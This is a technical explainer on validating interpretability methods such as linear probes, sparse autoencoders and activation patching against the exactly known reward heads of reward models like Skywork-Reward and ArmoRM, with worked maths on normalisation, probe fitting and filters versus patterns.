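# Using models with known readouts to validate probing and attribution methods

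## What a known readout is and why it can test interpretability methods

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of constants in its arithmetic, and no programmer decides what any of them stands for. To explain the network, researchers run a method on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The method usually returns either a direction in activation space that is supposed to encode a property such as truthfulness, or a list of components that are supposed to produce some behaviour.

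For most networks, including chat models, nobody knows the true directions against which to check a method's answer, so researchers have often accepted results that look sensible, a standard with a poor record. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier, before and after randomising the classifier's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, a widely used method, did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects comparable results for newer methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In a small demonstration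 in the paper, a simple classifier trained on the layers of a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, presumably because the layers still carried enough information about the words for the classifier to learn from.

One way to test an interpretability method is to run it where the right answer is already known. Reward models, which developers train on human preferences to give a response a single score, are one such case. Their last step is one weighted sum, and anyone with the model file can look up the weights.

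### The transformer and its residual stream

Reward models, like the chat models they score, are almost always transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

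$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Unrolling this over all $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right).$$

The final state is thus the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added. Any linear function of that state splits into one term per component, which is why many interpretability methods start from this decomposition. The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. For any one input, Barez and colleagues treat normalisation as approximately a linear map with a scaling factor, so it reweights the terms but still leaves a sum.

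### Reward models and the reward head

Chat model training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce high-scoring responses. People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so developers train a reward model to score them, using a smaller number of human judgements. Each judgement is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a response $y_c$ that a person chose, and a response $y_r$ that the person rejected.

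The step from pairs to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

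Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs. The loss is close to zero when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises further above the chosen one's.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the short textbook answer 1.23 and a long, wrong answer −0.92. The gap of 2.15 corresponds to a 90% probability that a judge prefers the short answer, and to a loss of about 0.11. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a raw reward score as an absolute utility.

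To build such a model, a developer takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that turns hidden states into next-token predictions, and puts a linear map to a single number in its place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the typical design. The new layer is the reward head:

$$r = w_r \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token of the response, after the last normalisation, $b$ is a constant, and $w_r$ is the reward direction. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two open models on which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tried out a software library for analysing reward models, $h$ and $w_r$ have 4,096 entries each. Subtracting the scores of two responses removes the constant:

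$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = w_r \cdot (h_c - h_r).$$

So the model's preference between two responses depends only on how far apart their final states are along $w_r$. Differences perpendicular to $w_r$ don't change the score.

A readout is the function that turns a model's hidden state into its output, and a known readout is one whose weights anyone with the model can read exactly. Reward heads are known readouts, and so is the final linear layer of a generative language model, which has one direction for every token in its vocabulary. But that layer has tens of thousands of directions, and the properties people most want to find in a chat model, such as whether it believes what it is writing, are not tokens. A reward model has one output, which is what its developers trained it to compute. An exception is ArmoRM, Nadaf's other test case, which scores 19 objectives and weights them differently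 for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction.

### The methods under test

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden states to predict a property, such as whether a response is polite. Its weights form a direction, and its accuracy on new examples measures how well a linear function can recover the property from those states. The reward head has the same form. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so if the layers below the head were frozen, training the head would amount to fitting a probe on differences of hidden states.

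Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be trained without choosing a property to look for in advance. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, plus a bias: $a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, where most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero. Each unit of the trained SAE is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents match features, the true directions in which the model stores information.

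Component attribution and activation patching are both used to find which parts of the network matter to the score. Component attribution projects each layer's output onto $w_r$ and takes the result as that layer's share. Because the residual stream is additive, the shares sum to the score once the initial vector, the constant and the final normalisation are accounted for. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input, runs the rest of the network, and records how the score changes. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients instead of a separate run for each component. Nadaf stresses that a share and a patching effect are different quantities, because the layers after a patched component respond to the change.

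### Four kinds of ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two senses of "ground truth". It can mean the process that generated the data, including the features that make a label correct, or it can mean the model's behaviour, meaning the features that influence its output. For example, if a reward model favours long answers, a correct explanation of the model must include length, even though length does not make an answer good. Interpretability methods must be tested against the model's behaviour. Researchers have four main ways to establish that behaviour, which differ in how much of it they fix.

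A *known readout* specifies only one direction at the last layer, but it does so exactly, and it comes from a model trained for practical use.

With a *known dictionary*, researchers generate activations without a network by adding up directions from a list, so they know every feature and every sample on which it is active. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The data fit the assumption that features are linear directions because the researchers built them that way, and no network computes anything with them.

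A *known algorithm* specifies the circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train more natural-looking transformers to follow such compiled circuits. A researcher then knows which components carry out the task and what each one computes, but the networks and tasks are small. *Pando* (2026) uses a looser version of the idea, training a known decision tree into a model, so a researcher knows which decision the model should reach on each input but not which components produce it.

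*Exhaustive intervention* needs no special model. Researchers patch every component in turn and keep the measured effects as the reference. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure of the behaviour (for a reward model, simply the score) and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation. They recommend checking attribution scores against these effects by correlation or by size of error. On the Skywork model, Nadaf patched all 64 attention and MLP blocks, which took about half an hour for one preference pair on a single graphics processor.

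Calling these measurements "ground truth" is slightly too strong, because the effect depends on the choice of $\tilde h_S$. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues face the same difficulty with inputs. Removing part of a natural image or table means replacing it with something else, which can produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. Redundancy is another problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that removing a component sometimes changes nothing, even though the component was contributing, because other pathways compensate. A measured effect is therefore reliable evidence about one intervention, but weaker evidence about what each component normally contributes.

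No option gives a complete answer for a realistic model. Synthetic dictionaries and compiled circuits are fully known but artificial. Reward heads and exhaustive patching apply to production models, but each covers only a small part of what happens inside them.

### What a reward head leaves open

The entries of $w_r$ are unlabeled. In the mitochondria example, the short answer was both more accurate and more concise, and Huo and colleagues use it to illustrate that the scores cannot show which of the two qualities the model rewarded. Reading $w_r$ from the file does not show this either. We can use the weights to compute the score of any final state, but we still have to find out which kinds of response produce high-scoring states.

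The head also doesn't show how earlier layers compute the score. The vector $w_r$ applies to the final state. In the middle layers, the information used to compute the score may lie along different directions, which later layers then convert. Projecting each layer's output onto $w_r$ identifies the layers that wrote the score into the residual stream, but those layers may only be passing on what much earlier layers computed.

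Knowing the head is also not enough to identify which features the model uses, because the final state can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the score. Huo and colleagues trained probes for six properties of a response, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, on the frozen states of many models. In the easier version of their test, the probes averaged 76.4% accuracy on FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, a reward model, and 71.8% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and family with no reward head. Most of what the probes picked up was therefore available without any reward training, so a good probe score is weak evidence that the reward depends on the property. Knowing $w_r$ does make it possible to rule out some features, since a feature whose direction at the final state is perpendicular to $w_r$ contributes nothing to the score there.

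### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Recovering the reward direction from final hidden states is among the easiest interpretability tasks. The target is a single number that the model computes linearly, and training has shaped the hidden states to make it available. The labels are exact, and each requires only one run of the model. A method that fails at this task is unlikely to recover a property that a chat model represents in an unknown form at an unknown layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about SAEs and call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test".

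Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound method passes an easy test 98% of the time and an unsound one passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. Starting from even odds, the probability that the method is sound rises to 62% after a pass and falls to 5% after a failure.

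The argument depends on sound methods rarely failing, and a badly chosen test can break that condition. In the invented figures, if sound methods fail the test 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of soundness only from 50% to 43%. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised this objection to the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. In a picture that contains only one handwritten digit, a method should highlight the digit for a trained network, and it may well do the same for a random network. Similar maps are therefore not evidence that the method is unsound. When Yona and Greenfeld added a second object to the picture and trained networks to attend to only one of the two, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. They also objected that guided backpropagation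 and plain gradients both passed once the tasks were repaired, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

A known readout improves on the randomisation test in one respect. A method can pass a randomisation test by returning anything that changes with the weights, but to pass on a reward head it has to return something close to a particular vector. In 4,096 dimensions, an arbitrary direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to that vector, so a method is unlikely to pass by luck, and passing is stronger evidence for the method than passing a randomisation test.

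However, Yona and Greenfeld's first objection still applies in full. A mismatch with $w_r$ counts against a method only if the method should have returned $w_r$. Subtracting the average hidden state of bad responses from that of good ones gives the direction in which the states move as quality rises, which need not match the weights that read the states. Before running the comparison, a researcher must work out how closely a sound method would agree with $w_r$ on this model and data.

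## Extracting the reward direction from a reward model

To compare a method's answer with $w_r$, a researcher needs the vector and hidden states in the same coordinates as the reward head's input. Extracting the vector takes a few lines of code. Researchers make more mistakes with the hidden states, because modelling software can return several vectors that could each be mistaken for the "last hidden state", and only one of them is the head's input.

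### From the model file to a matching score

The first step is to choose a model whose score is a linear function of its final state. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a convenient choice. Skywork built it on the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained it on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets, and gave it a head with a single output. In October 2024 it ranked first among 8B models on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The version matters because Nadaf's experiments use RewardBench pairs, and for v0.2 Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a newer series, but Nadaf measured the older model.

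The second step is to read the weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the head of a Llama reward model is a layer called "score". Its weight matrix has a single row of 4,096 numbers, which is $w_r$. The layer has no bias term, so $b = 0$.

Nadaf's reward-lens library automates this lookup. It loads a reward model from Hugging Face, finds the head, and attaches hooks, small functions that copy or replace activations while the model runs. Nadaf built it from scratch because the standard toolkit for language models, TransformerLens, assumes that the output is a distribution over tokens. The library has adapters for Llama, Mistral, Gemma-2 and ArmoRM. For other models it searches for common names such as "classifier" or "reward_head", and otherwise falls back on the last linear layer in a stack. Users should check that fallback by hand, because if the head has a nonlinear step inside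 it, its last linear layer takes a vector internal to the head as input, and the hidden state has no single reward direction. Nadaf excludes nonlinear heads by design.

The third step is to cache the hidden state at the last token of each response. Software that scores several responses at once pads the shorter ones to equal length, so the last position may hold a padding token. Counting the real tokens and subtracting one gives the right position only if the padding comes after the text. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrected this error in one of the Transformers classifiers, which had been reading too early a token and returning wrong outputs without warning. The reward-lens library also counts tokens, which is safe because it pads after the text.

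Skywork warns that one common way of preparing a conversation inserts the beginning-of-text token twice, and users have to remove the duplicate. The Transformers code for Llama applies the final norm before it stores the last entry in its list of hidden states, so the head can be applied to that entry directly. A hook on the last layer captures the state before the norm, so the norm has to be applied before the head.

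The last step is to recompute the score and compare it with the model's own. In Skywork's published example, Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and splits the rest equally among herself and two siblings. The 8B model gives 13.6875 to the correct answer, three apples each, and −9.1875 to a response that divides the nine apples between only two people. Both scores are multiples of 1/16 because the model runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. A more precise calculation from the same cached state should agree to within about 0.03, the largest error that rounding the output can introduce for scores of this size.

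The check is worth running on a few hundred responses of different lengths. The numbers themselves should match, because a high correlation can hide an error. A pipeline that skips the norm may still rank most responses roughly correctly, and a researcher who looked only at the correlation would then test every method against a slightly wrong vector.

### The final normalisation

Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, the gain. Write $h_L$ for the residual stream after the last layer, $\gamma$ for the vector of gains, and $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The state that the head reads is

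$$h = \frac{\gamma \odot h_L}{\rho(h_L)}, \qquad \rho(h_L) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h_L\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is 4,096, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero ($10^{-5}$ in the configuration that RLHFlow published for ArmoRM). Substituting this into the reward head gives

$$r = w_r \cdot h + b = \frac{(\gamma \odot w_r)\cdot h_L}{\rho(h_L)} + b.$$

The direction that matters before the norm is therefore $\tilde w = \gamma \odot w_r$. The gains are also in the model file, so anyone can compute $\tilde w$ as exactly as $w_r$. Gemma models store the gain minus one, so their multiplier is $1 + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the stored value. The right reference is $w_r$ for a probe trained on normalised states and $\tilde w$ for one trained on the raw residual stream.

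How much this matters depends on how unequal the gains are. If their sizes are unrelated to the entries of $w_r$, the cosine between the two directions is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean. With $c = 0.3$ the cosine is 0.96. With $c = 0.5$ it is 0.89, which is the agreement a researcher using the wrong reference would report for a method that had recovered the direction perfectly.

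The divisor $\rho$ is harder to deal with because it differs from response to response. Suppose the chosen response has $\tilde w \cdot h_L = 12$ and $\rho = 3$, while the rejected one has $\tilde w \cdot h_L = 10$ and $\rho = 2$. The chosen response is ahead by 2 before the norm, but dividing by $\rho$ gives it a score of 4 and the rejected one a score of 5. The difference between two states therefore determines the difference between their scores only if both states are taken after the norm.

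Nadaf's reward-lens paper is ambiguous on this point. It describes the final norm as absorbed into $w_r$, but its formulas project each component's raw output onto $w_r$ without applying the norm, so the projections add up to $w_r \cdot h_L + b$. The paper also states that the contributions should add up to the model's own reward to floating-point precision, and that the library's tests check this. For a model with RMSNorm the two totals generally differ, because a fixed vector can absorb the norm's gain but not its divisor, which changes with every response.

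Both statements can hold for a model without a final norm, which might describe a toy model in a test suite but does not describe Skywork. They can also hold if the code applies the gain, and the divisor from that particular run, to every component before projecting it. The contribution of a component with output $u$ is then

$$\frac{(\gamma \odot w_r) \cdot u}{\rho(h_L)},$$

and these contributions do sum exactly to the score once the initial vector and the bias are included. On that reading the formulas in the paper are shorthand. Anyone using the library can find out for a given model by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the score. For one response, leaving out the divisor multiplies every contribution by the same factor and keeps their ranking, but leaving out the gain can change the ranking. For a pair of responses, as in the numerical example, leaving out the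 divisor can even reverse the sign of the total.

### What preference data leave undetermined

Knowing $w_r$ exactly does not mean that the training data determined every part of it. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Take any function $k(x)$ of the prompt alone and define

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + k(x).$$

The added term cancels in every training pair, so $r'$ has the same loss as $r$ and predicts the same preferences. Suppose a model scores two responses to one prompt 5 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 1 and −1. Adding 10 to the second pair raises its scores to 11 and 9, above both scores in the first pair. The difference within each pair is still 2, so the preference data fits both sets of scores equally well.

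The same freedom exists in the weights. Since the loss depends on $w_r$ only through $w_r \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, any part of $w_r$ that is perpendicular to all of these differences has no effect on it. For example, if the final state stored the prompt's topic along some direction, identically for every response, the head could give that direction any weight. With 80,000 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, probably very few directions are completely free. But responses to the same prompt may differ only slightly along many directions. The data constrain the weights weakly along those directions, so initialisation and other details of training have more influence.

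This complicates the choice of labels for a test. The model really does use all of $w_r$, including the parts that preferences barely constrained, and raw scores collected over many prompts reflect all of it. A probe trained on such scores may owe some of its accuracy to recognising the prompt. One remedy is to collect several responses per prompt and subtract the prompt's average from both the scores and the states. Because the head is linear,

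$$r(x,y) - \bar r(x) = w_r \cdot \big(h(x,y) - \bar h(x)\big)$$

still holds exactly, and $k(x)$ has dropped out. The cost is that centred data contain little information about directions in which responses to the same prompt hardly differ. A probe could disagree with $w_r$ there without having made any mistake about preferences.

### ArmoRM and its nineteen directions

ArmoRM has several linear heads where Skywork has one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed it, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, so that people could break its score down into named qualities. They froze the layers of an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and fitted a linear regression from the final state to ratings of 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each row of the resulting matrix is therefore a linear probe. Unlike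 Skywork's head, the rows were fitted to absolute ratings, so adding a constant to every prediction for one prompt would generally have raised their loss.

A second network, the gate, weights the objectives. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, passes it through three hidden layers, and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the model that supplied its frozen layers.

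If $w_i$ is the row for objective $i$ and $c_i(x)$ is its coefficient after the gate and the verbosity correction, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{19} c_i(x)\, w_i\Big)\cdot h(x,y).$$

The coefficients depend only on the prompt, so ArmoRM has an exact reward direction for each prompt but no single direction across prompts. Wang and colleagues' documentation for the model includes code that computes the coefficients and checks that they reproduce the score to within about 0.001.

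By default, reward-lens uses the plain average of the 19 rows, which Nadaf considers the right approximation for aggregate analyses. The average gives every row a coefficient of 1/19, or about 0.053, but the real coefficients can be far from that. In the documentation's example, a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", the three largest in absolute size are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The average therefore gives verbosity the wrong sign for this prompt. Code complexity has the largest coefficient even though the prompt is about synonyms, which suggests that the names of the objectives are an unreliable guide to what the rows contribute.

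Nadaf's measurements also suggest that the average is a rough fit. He added six concept vectors, such as one for agreement, to the hidden states and recorded how fast the score changed. If the reference direction were the true one, the rate of change divided by the vector's cosine with that direction should be about the same for all six. In his figures, this ratio is between 2.8 and 3.0 on Skywork but ranges from 0.05 to 0.10 on ArmoRM. Rounding may explain some of the spread on ArmoRM, since its scores are tiny, but it probably doesn't explain a factor of two.

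Disagreement with the average row therefore doesn't show that a method is wrong. Researchers can instead compute ArmoRM's exact direction for each prompt, or use FsfairX, which has a single linear head on the same frozen layers. The two models should produce the same final states when given identical input tokens, so researchers get two known readouts of the same activations.

### How far back the direction reaches

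Many interpretability methods work on middle layers, and it is tempting to carry $w_r$ back to them. The Reward Lens, the central tool in Nadaf's library, does this. It applies the head to the residual stream after each layer $\ell$ and tracks the gap between the two responses of a preference pair:

$$\Delta_\ell = w_r \cdot h_\ell(x,y_c) - w_r \cdot h_\ell(x,y_r).$$

Nadaf summarises each pair by the first layer at which $\Delta_\ell$ reaches half its final value, as a fraction of the model's depth. He used 200 RewardBench pairs for each quality except verbosity, which had 95. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs.

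| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

On Skywork, half the gap typically appears only around the 29th of 32 layers. On ArmoRM it appears earlier and at much less consistent depths, which Nadaf interprets as a sign of the model's many objectives. The measurement may be partly responsible, because the lens projects ArmoRM's states onto the average row, which is not the direction the model uses for any particular prompt. The rule also records the first crossing, so when the final gap is small, a slight fluctuation in an early layer can cross the halfway mark by chance. Correctness has the smallest final gap on ArmoRM, 0.02 on average, and also the earliest and most scattered depths.

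Even the cleaner Skywork result does not show that the model computes its preference in late layers, because training fitted $w_r$ only to the final state. Suppose layer 15 stores whether an answer is correct along a direction $u$ perpendicular to $w_r$, and layer 29 reads $u$ and writes the result along $w_r$. The lens would show nothing until layer 29, while a probe at layer 15 would correctly find $u$, even though its cosine with $w_r$ is zero. The information might also sit at an earlier token until attention moves it to the last one. Ignoring the norm, a lens reading is the score the model would give if all later layers added nothing, so treating it as the model's preference at that layer is an assumption. The tuned lens, a common remedy in language models, trains a correction for each layer, but a trained readout is itself a kind of probe, so it can't serve as a known answer for validating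 other probes.

The gradient of the reward avoids this assumption. It gives the direction in which a small change to a layer's state would raise the score fastest, taking the later layers into account. At the last layer, differentiating the formula with RMSNorm gives

$$\nabla_{h_L} r = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde w - \frac{\tilde w \cdot h_L}{d\rho^2}\, h_L\right).$$

With $\varepsilon$ negligible, this is $\tilde w$ with its component along $h_L$ removed, divided by $\rho$. The component disappears because lengthening $h_L$ does not change the score. To go back one layer, write the layer as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, holding the earlier tokens fixed, and let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F_\ell$. Then

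$$\nabla_{h_{\ell-1}} r = (I + J_\ell)^\top\, \nabla_{h_\ell} r.$$

Projecting an earlier state onto the final direction amounts to dropping $J_\ell$ at every layer. For a state at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the product of the 16 factors expands into $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ terms, and the projection keeps one of them. That term may be large, but we can't determine its size from the head's weights.

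A single backward pass computes the gradient at every layer. The gradient is exact for the response it was computed on, but it applies only to small changes, and it differs between responses because each $J_\ell$ depends on the activations. Averaging over many inputs gives one direction per layer. The Jacobian lens does something similar for the tokens of a language model. *R-lens*, a post proposing a correction to the Jacobian lens, suggests that errors accumulate on the way back through the layers and make the lens less accurate in the early layers.

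Before using an averaged gradient as a reference, a researcher can measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of different responses at each layer. The average is a reasonable stand-in for a known direction at layers where the similarities are close to one, but a layer where they are low has no single direction for a probe to recover.

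## Testing linear probes against a known direction

How closely a sound probe should agree with the reward direction depends on the fitting method and on how the states vary.

Here $w$ is the reward direction $w_r$, and $h$ is the final state after the norm, minus the average state. Up to a constant, the reward is $r = w \cdot h$. The diagonal entries of the states' covariance matrix $S$ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

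Two dimensions are enough to show most of what can happen. Let

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (0.1,\ 1).$$

The first coordinate, $h_1$, has a standard deviation of 10, and the second, $h_2$, has a standard deviation of 1. The reward is $0.1h_1 + h_2$. Each term has a variance of 1, so both coordinates contribute equally to the variation in the reward, even though the weight vector $w = (0.1, 1)$ points almost entirely along the second.

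### What each probe recovers

Least-squares regression chooses the vector $v$ that minimises the average of $(r - v \cdot h)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Sv = Sw$, so $v = w$ for any distribution of states where $S$ has an inverse.

Most probes use yes-or-no labels instead of scores, and researchers usually fit them by logistic regression. Suppose the label depends on the state only through $r$, so that a response with a higher reward is more likely to be labeled "good". If the states are Gaussian, the fitted direction is right even when that probability doesn't follow a logistic curve in $r$. The probe's output $v \cdot h$ is the sum of a multiple of $r$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $r$. For Gaussian states, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder is also independent of the label and only adds noise to the prediction. The logistic loss is convex, so zero-mean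 noise can only raise its average. The remainder is therefore zero for the best $v$, which means that $v$ is a multiple of $w$.

The argument requires the remainder to average zero at every value of $r$. Gaussian states satisfy this, but states built from sparse features, like those in SynthSAEBench, need not. Labeling states by thresholding the score also makes the two classes perfectly separable. In logistic regression, doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so the fitted weights depend on the penalty or on when training stops. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities solves both problems. Logistic regression on differences between states is then the correct model, and with enough data it returns $w$ for any distribution of states.

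The difference of class means is the simplest probe, and it generally does not return $w$. For Gaussian states, the average state among responses with reward $r$ is

$$E[h \mid r] = \frac{Sw}{w^\top S w}\, r.$$

Averaging this over the good responses and over the bad ones, then subtracting, gives a multiple of $Sw$. In the example, $Sw = (10, 1)$. If "good" means a reward above zero, the class means are 11.3 apart on the first coordinate and 1.13 apart on the second. Both gaps are 1.13 standard deviations, so the coordinates separate the classes equally well, but the first gap is ten times larger in raw units. The cosine between $(10, 1)$ and $w$ is only 0.20. The scores $10h_1 + h_2$ still correlate 0.71 with the reward, because they depend almost entirely on $h_1$, which accounts for half of the reward's variance.

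Multiplying the difference of means by $S^{-1}$ undoes the distortion, giving $(10/100,\ 1/1) = (0.1,\ 1)$. Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction using the within-class covariance and gets the same direction.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $k\lVert v \rVert^2$ to the average squared error. Its solution is

$$v_k = (S + kI)^{-1} S w.$$

Along a principal axis of $S$ with variance $s$, the penalty multiplies the corresponding part of $w$ by $s/(s+k)$. This barely changes the parts of $w$ along high-variance axes but shrinks those along low-variance axes towards zero. As $k$ grows, the probe's direction moves from $w$ towards $Sw$. With $k = 10$ in the example, the two factors are 0.91 and 0.09, and the probe points along $(1, 1)$. A penalised logistic probe behaves similarly, and under a very strong penalty its weights point along the difference of means.

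| Probe | Direction | Cosine with $w$ | Correlation of its scores with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, $k = 1$ | (0.2, 1) | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Ridge, $k = 10$ | (1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ridge, $k = 100$ | (5.05, 1) | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | (10, 1) | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example this makes ridge harmless, because both coordinates then have a variance of 1 and the penalty shrinks their weights equally. Real activations vary most along directions that mix many coordinates, so standardising removes only part of the distortion. Researchers must then convert the probe's weights back to the original coordinates before comparing them with the known direction. In the example, the weights on the standardised coordinates are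 $(1, 1)$, and dividing them by the standard deviations, 10 and 1, gives $(0.1, 1)$. Skipping that step gives a cosine of 0.77 for a probe that recovered the reward direction perfectly.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the difference between $w$ and $Sw$ when they tried to read brain maps off the weights of classifiers. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, called the two vectors filters and patterns. A filter is the direction along which to read a quantity from the data. A pattern is the direction in which the data move when the quantity changes. For a single output, they proved that the pattern belonging to a filter $w$ is

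$$a = \frac{Sw}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)}.$$

In one of their examples, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first isolates the brain signal, so the filter is $(1, -1)$. A reader who took large weights as evidence of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second sensor also picks up the brain signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, which assigns the signal to the first sensor only.

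Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with a known signal pattern, each with 64 channels and 1,000 samples. Patterns computed from logistic classifiers correlated between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true pattern. The classifiers' weights correlated 0.44 with it without a penalty, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression. The increase fits the ridge formula, in which a penalty moves the weights towards the pattern. The penalised weights are still not a good substitute for the pattern, and Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on regularisation to make them one.

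In their simulations the right answer was the pattern, but a reward head is a filter. Although its cosine with $w$ is 0.20, the difference of means correctly describes how high-reward states differ from low-reward ones. It does not describe how the head computes reward from those states.

Whether a method passes a test can depend on which direction it is meant to recover. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that any explanation method for neural networks should at least work on a linear model. They faulted guided backpropagation, among others, for returning a linear model's filter instead of the signal's direction. If the test is to recover the weights of a reward head, returning the filter would be a perfect result.

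Their toy example is also relevant to interpreting $w_r$. The signal lies along $(1, 0)$, a distractor lies along $(1, 1)$, and the best filter is $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the distractor. Rotating the distractor rotates the filter, even though the signal stays fixed. Part of a reward direction may likewise cancel variation unrelated to quality, so a large entry in $w_r$ does not by itself show that the model rewards whatever that coordinate represents.

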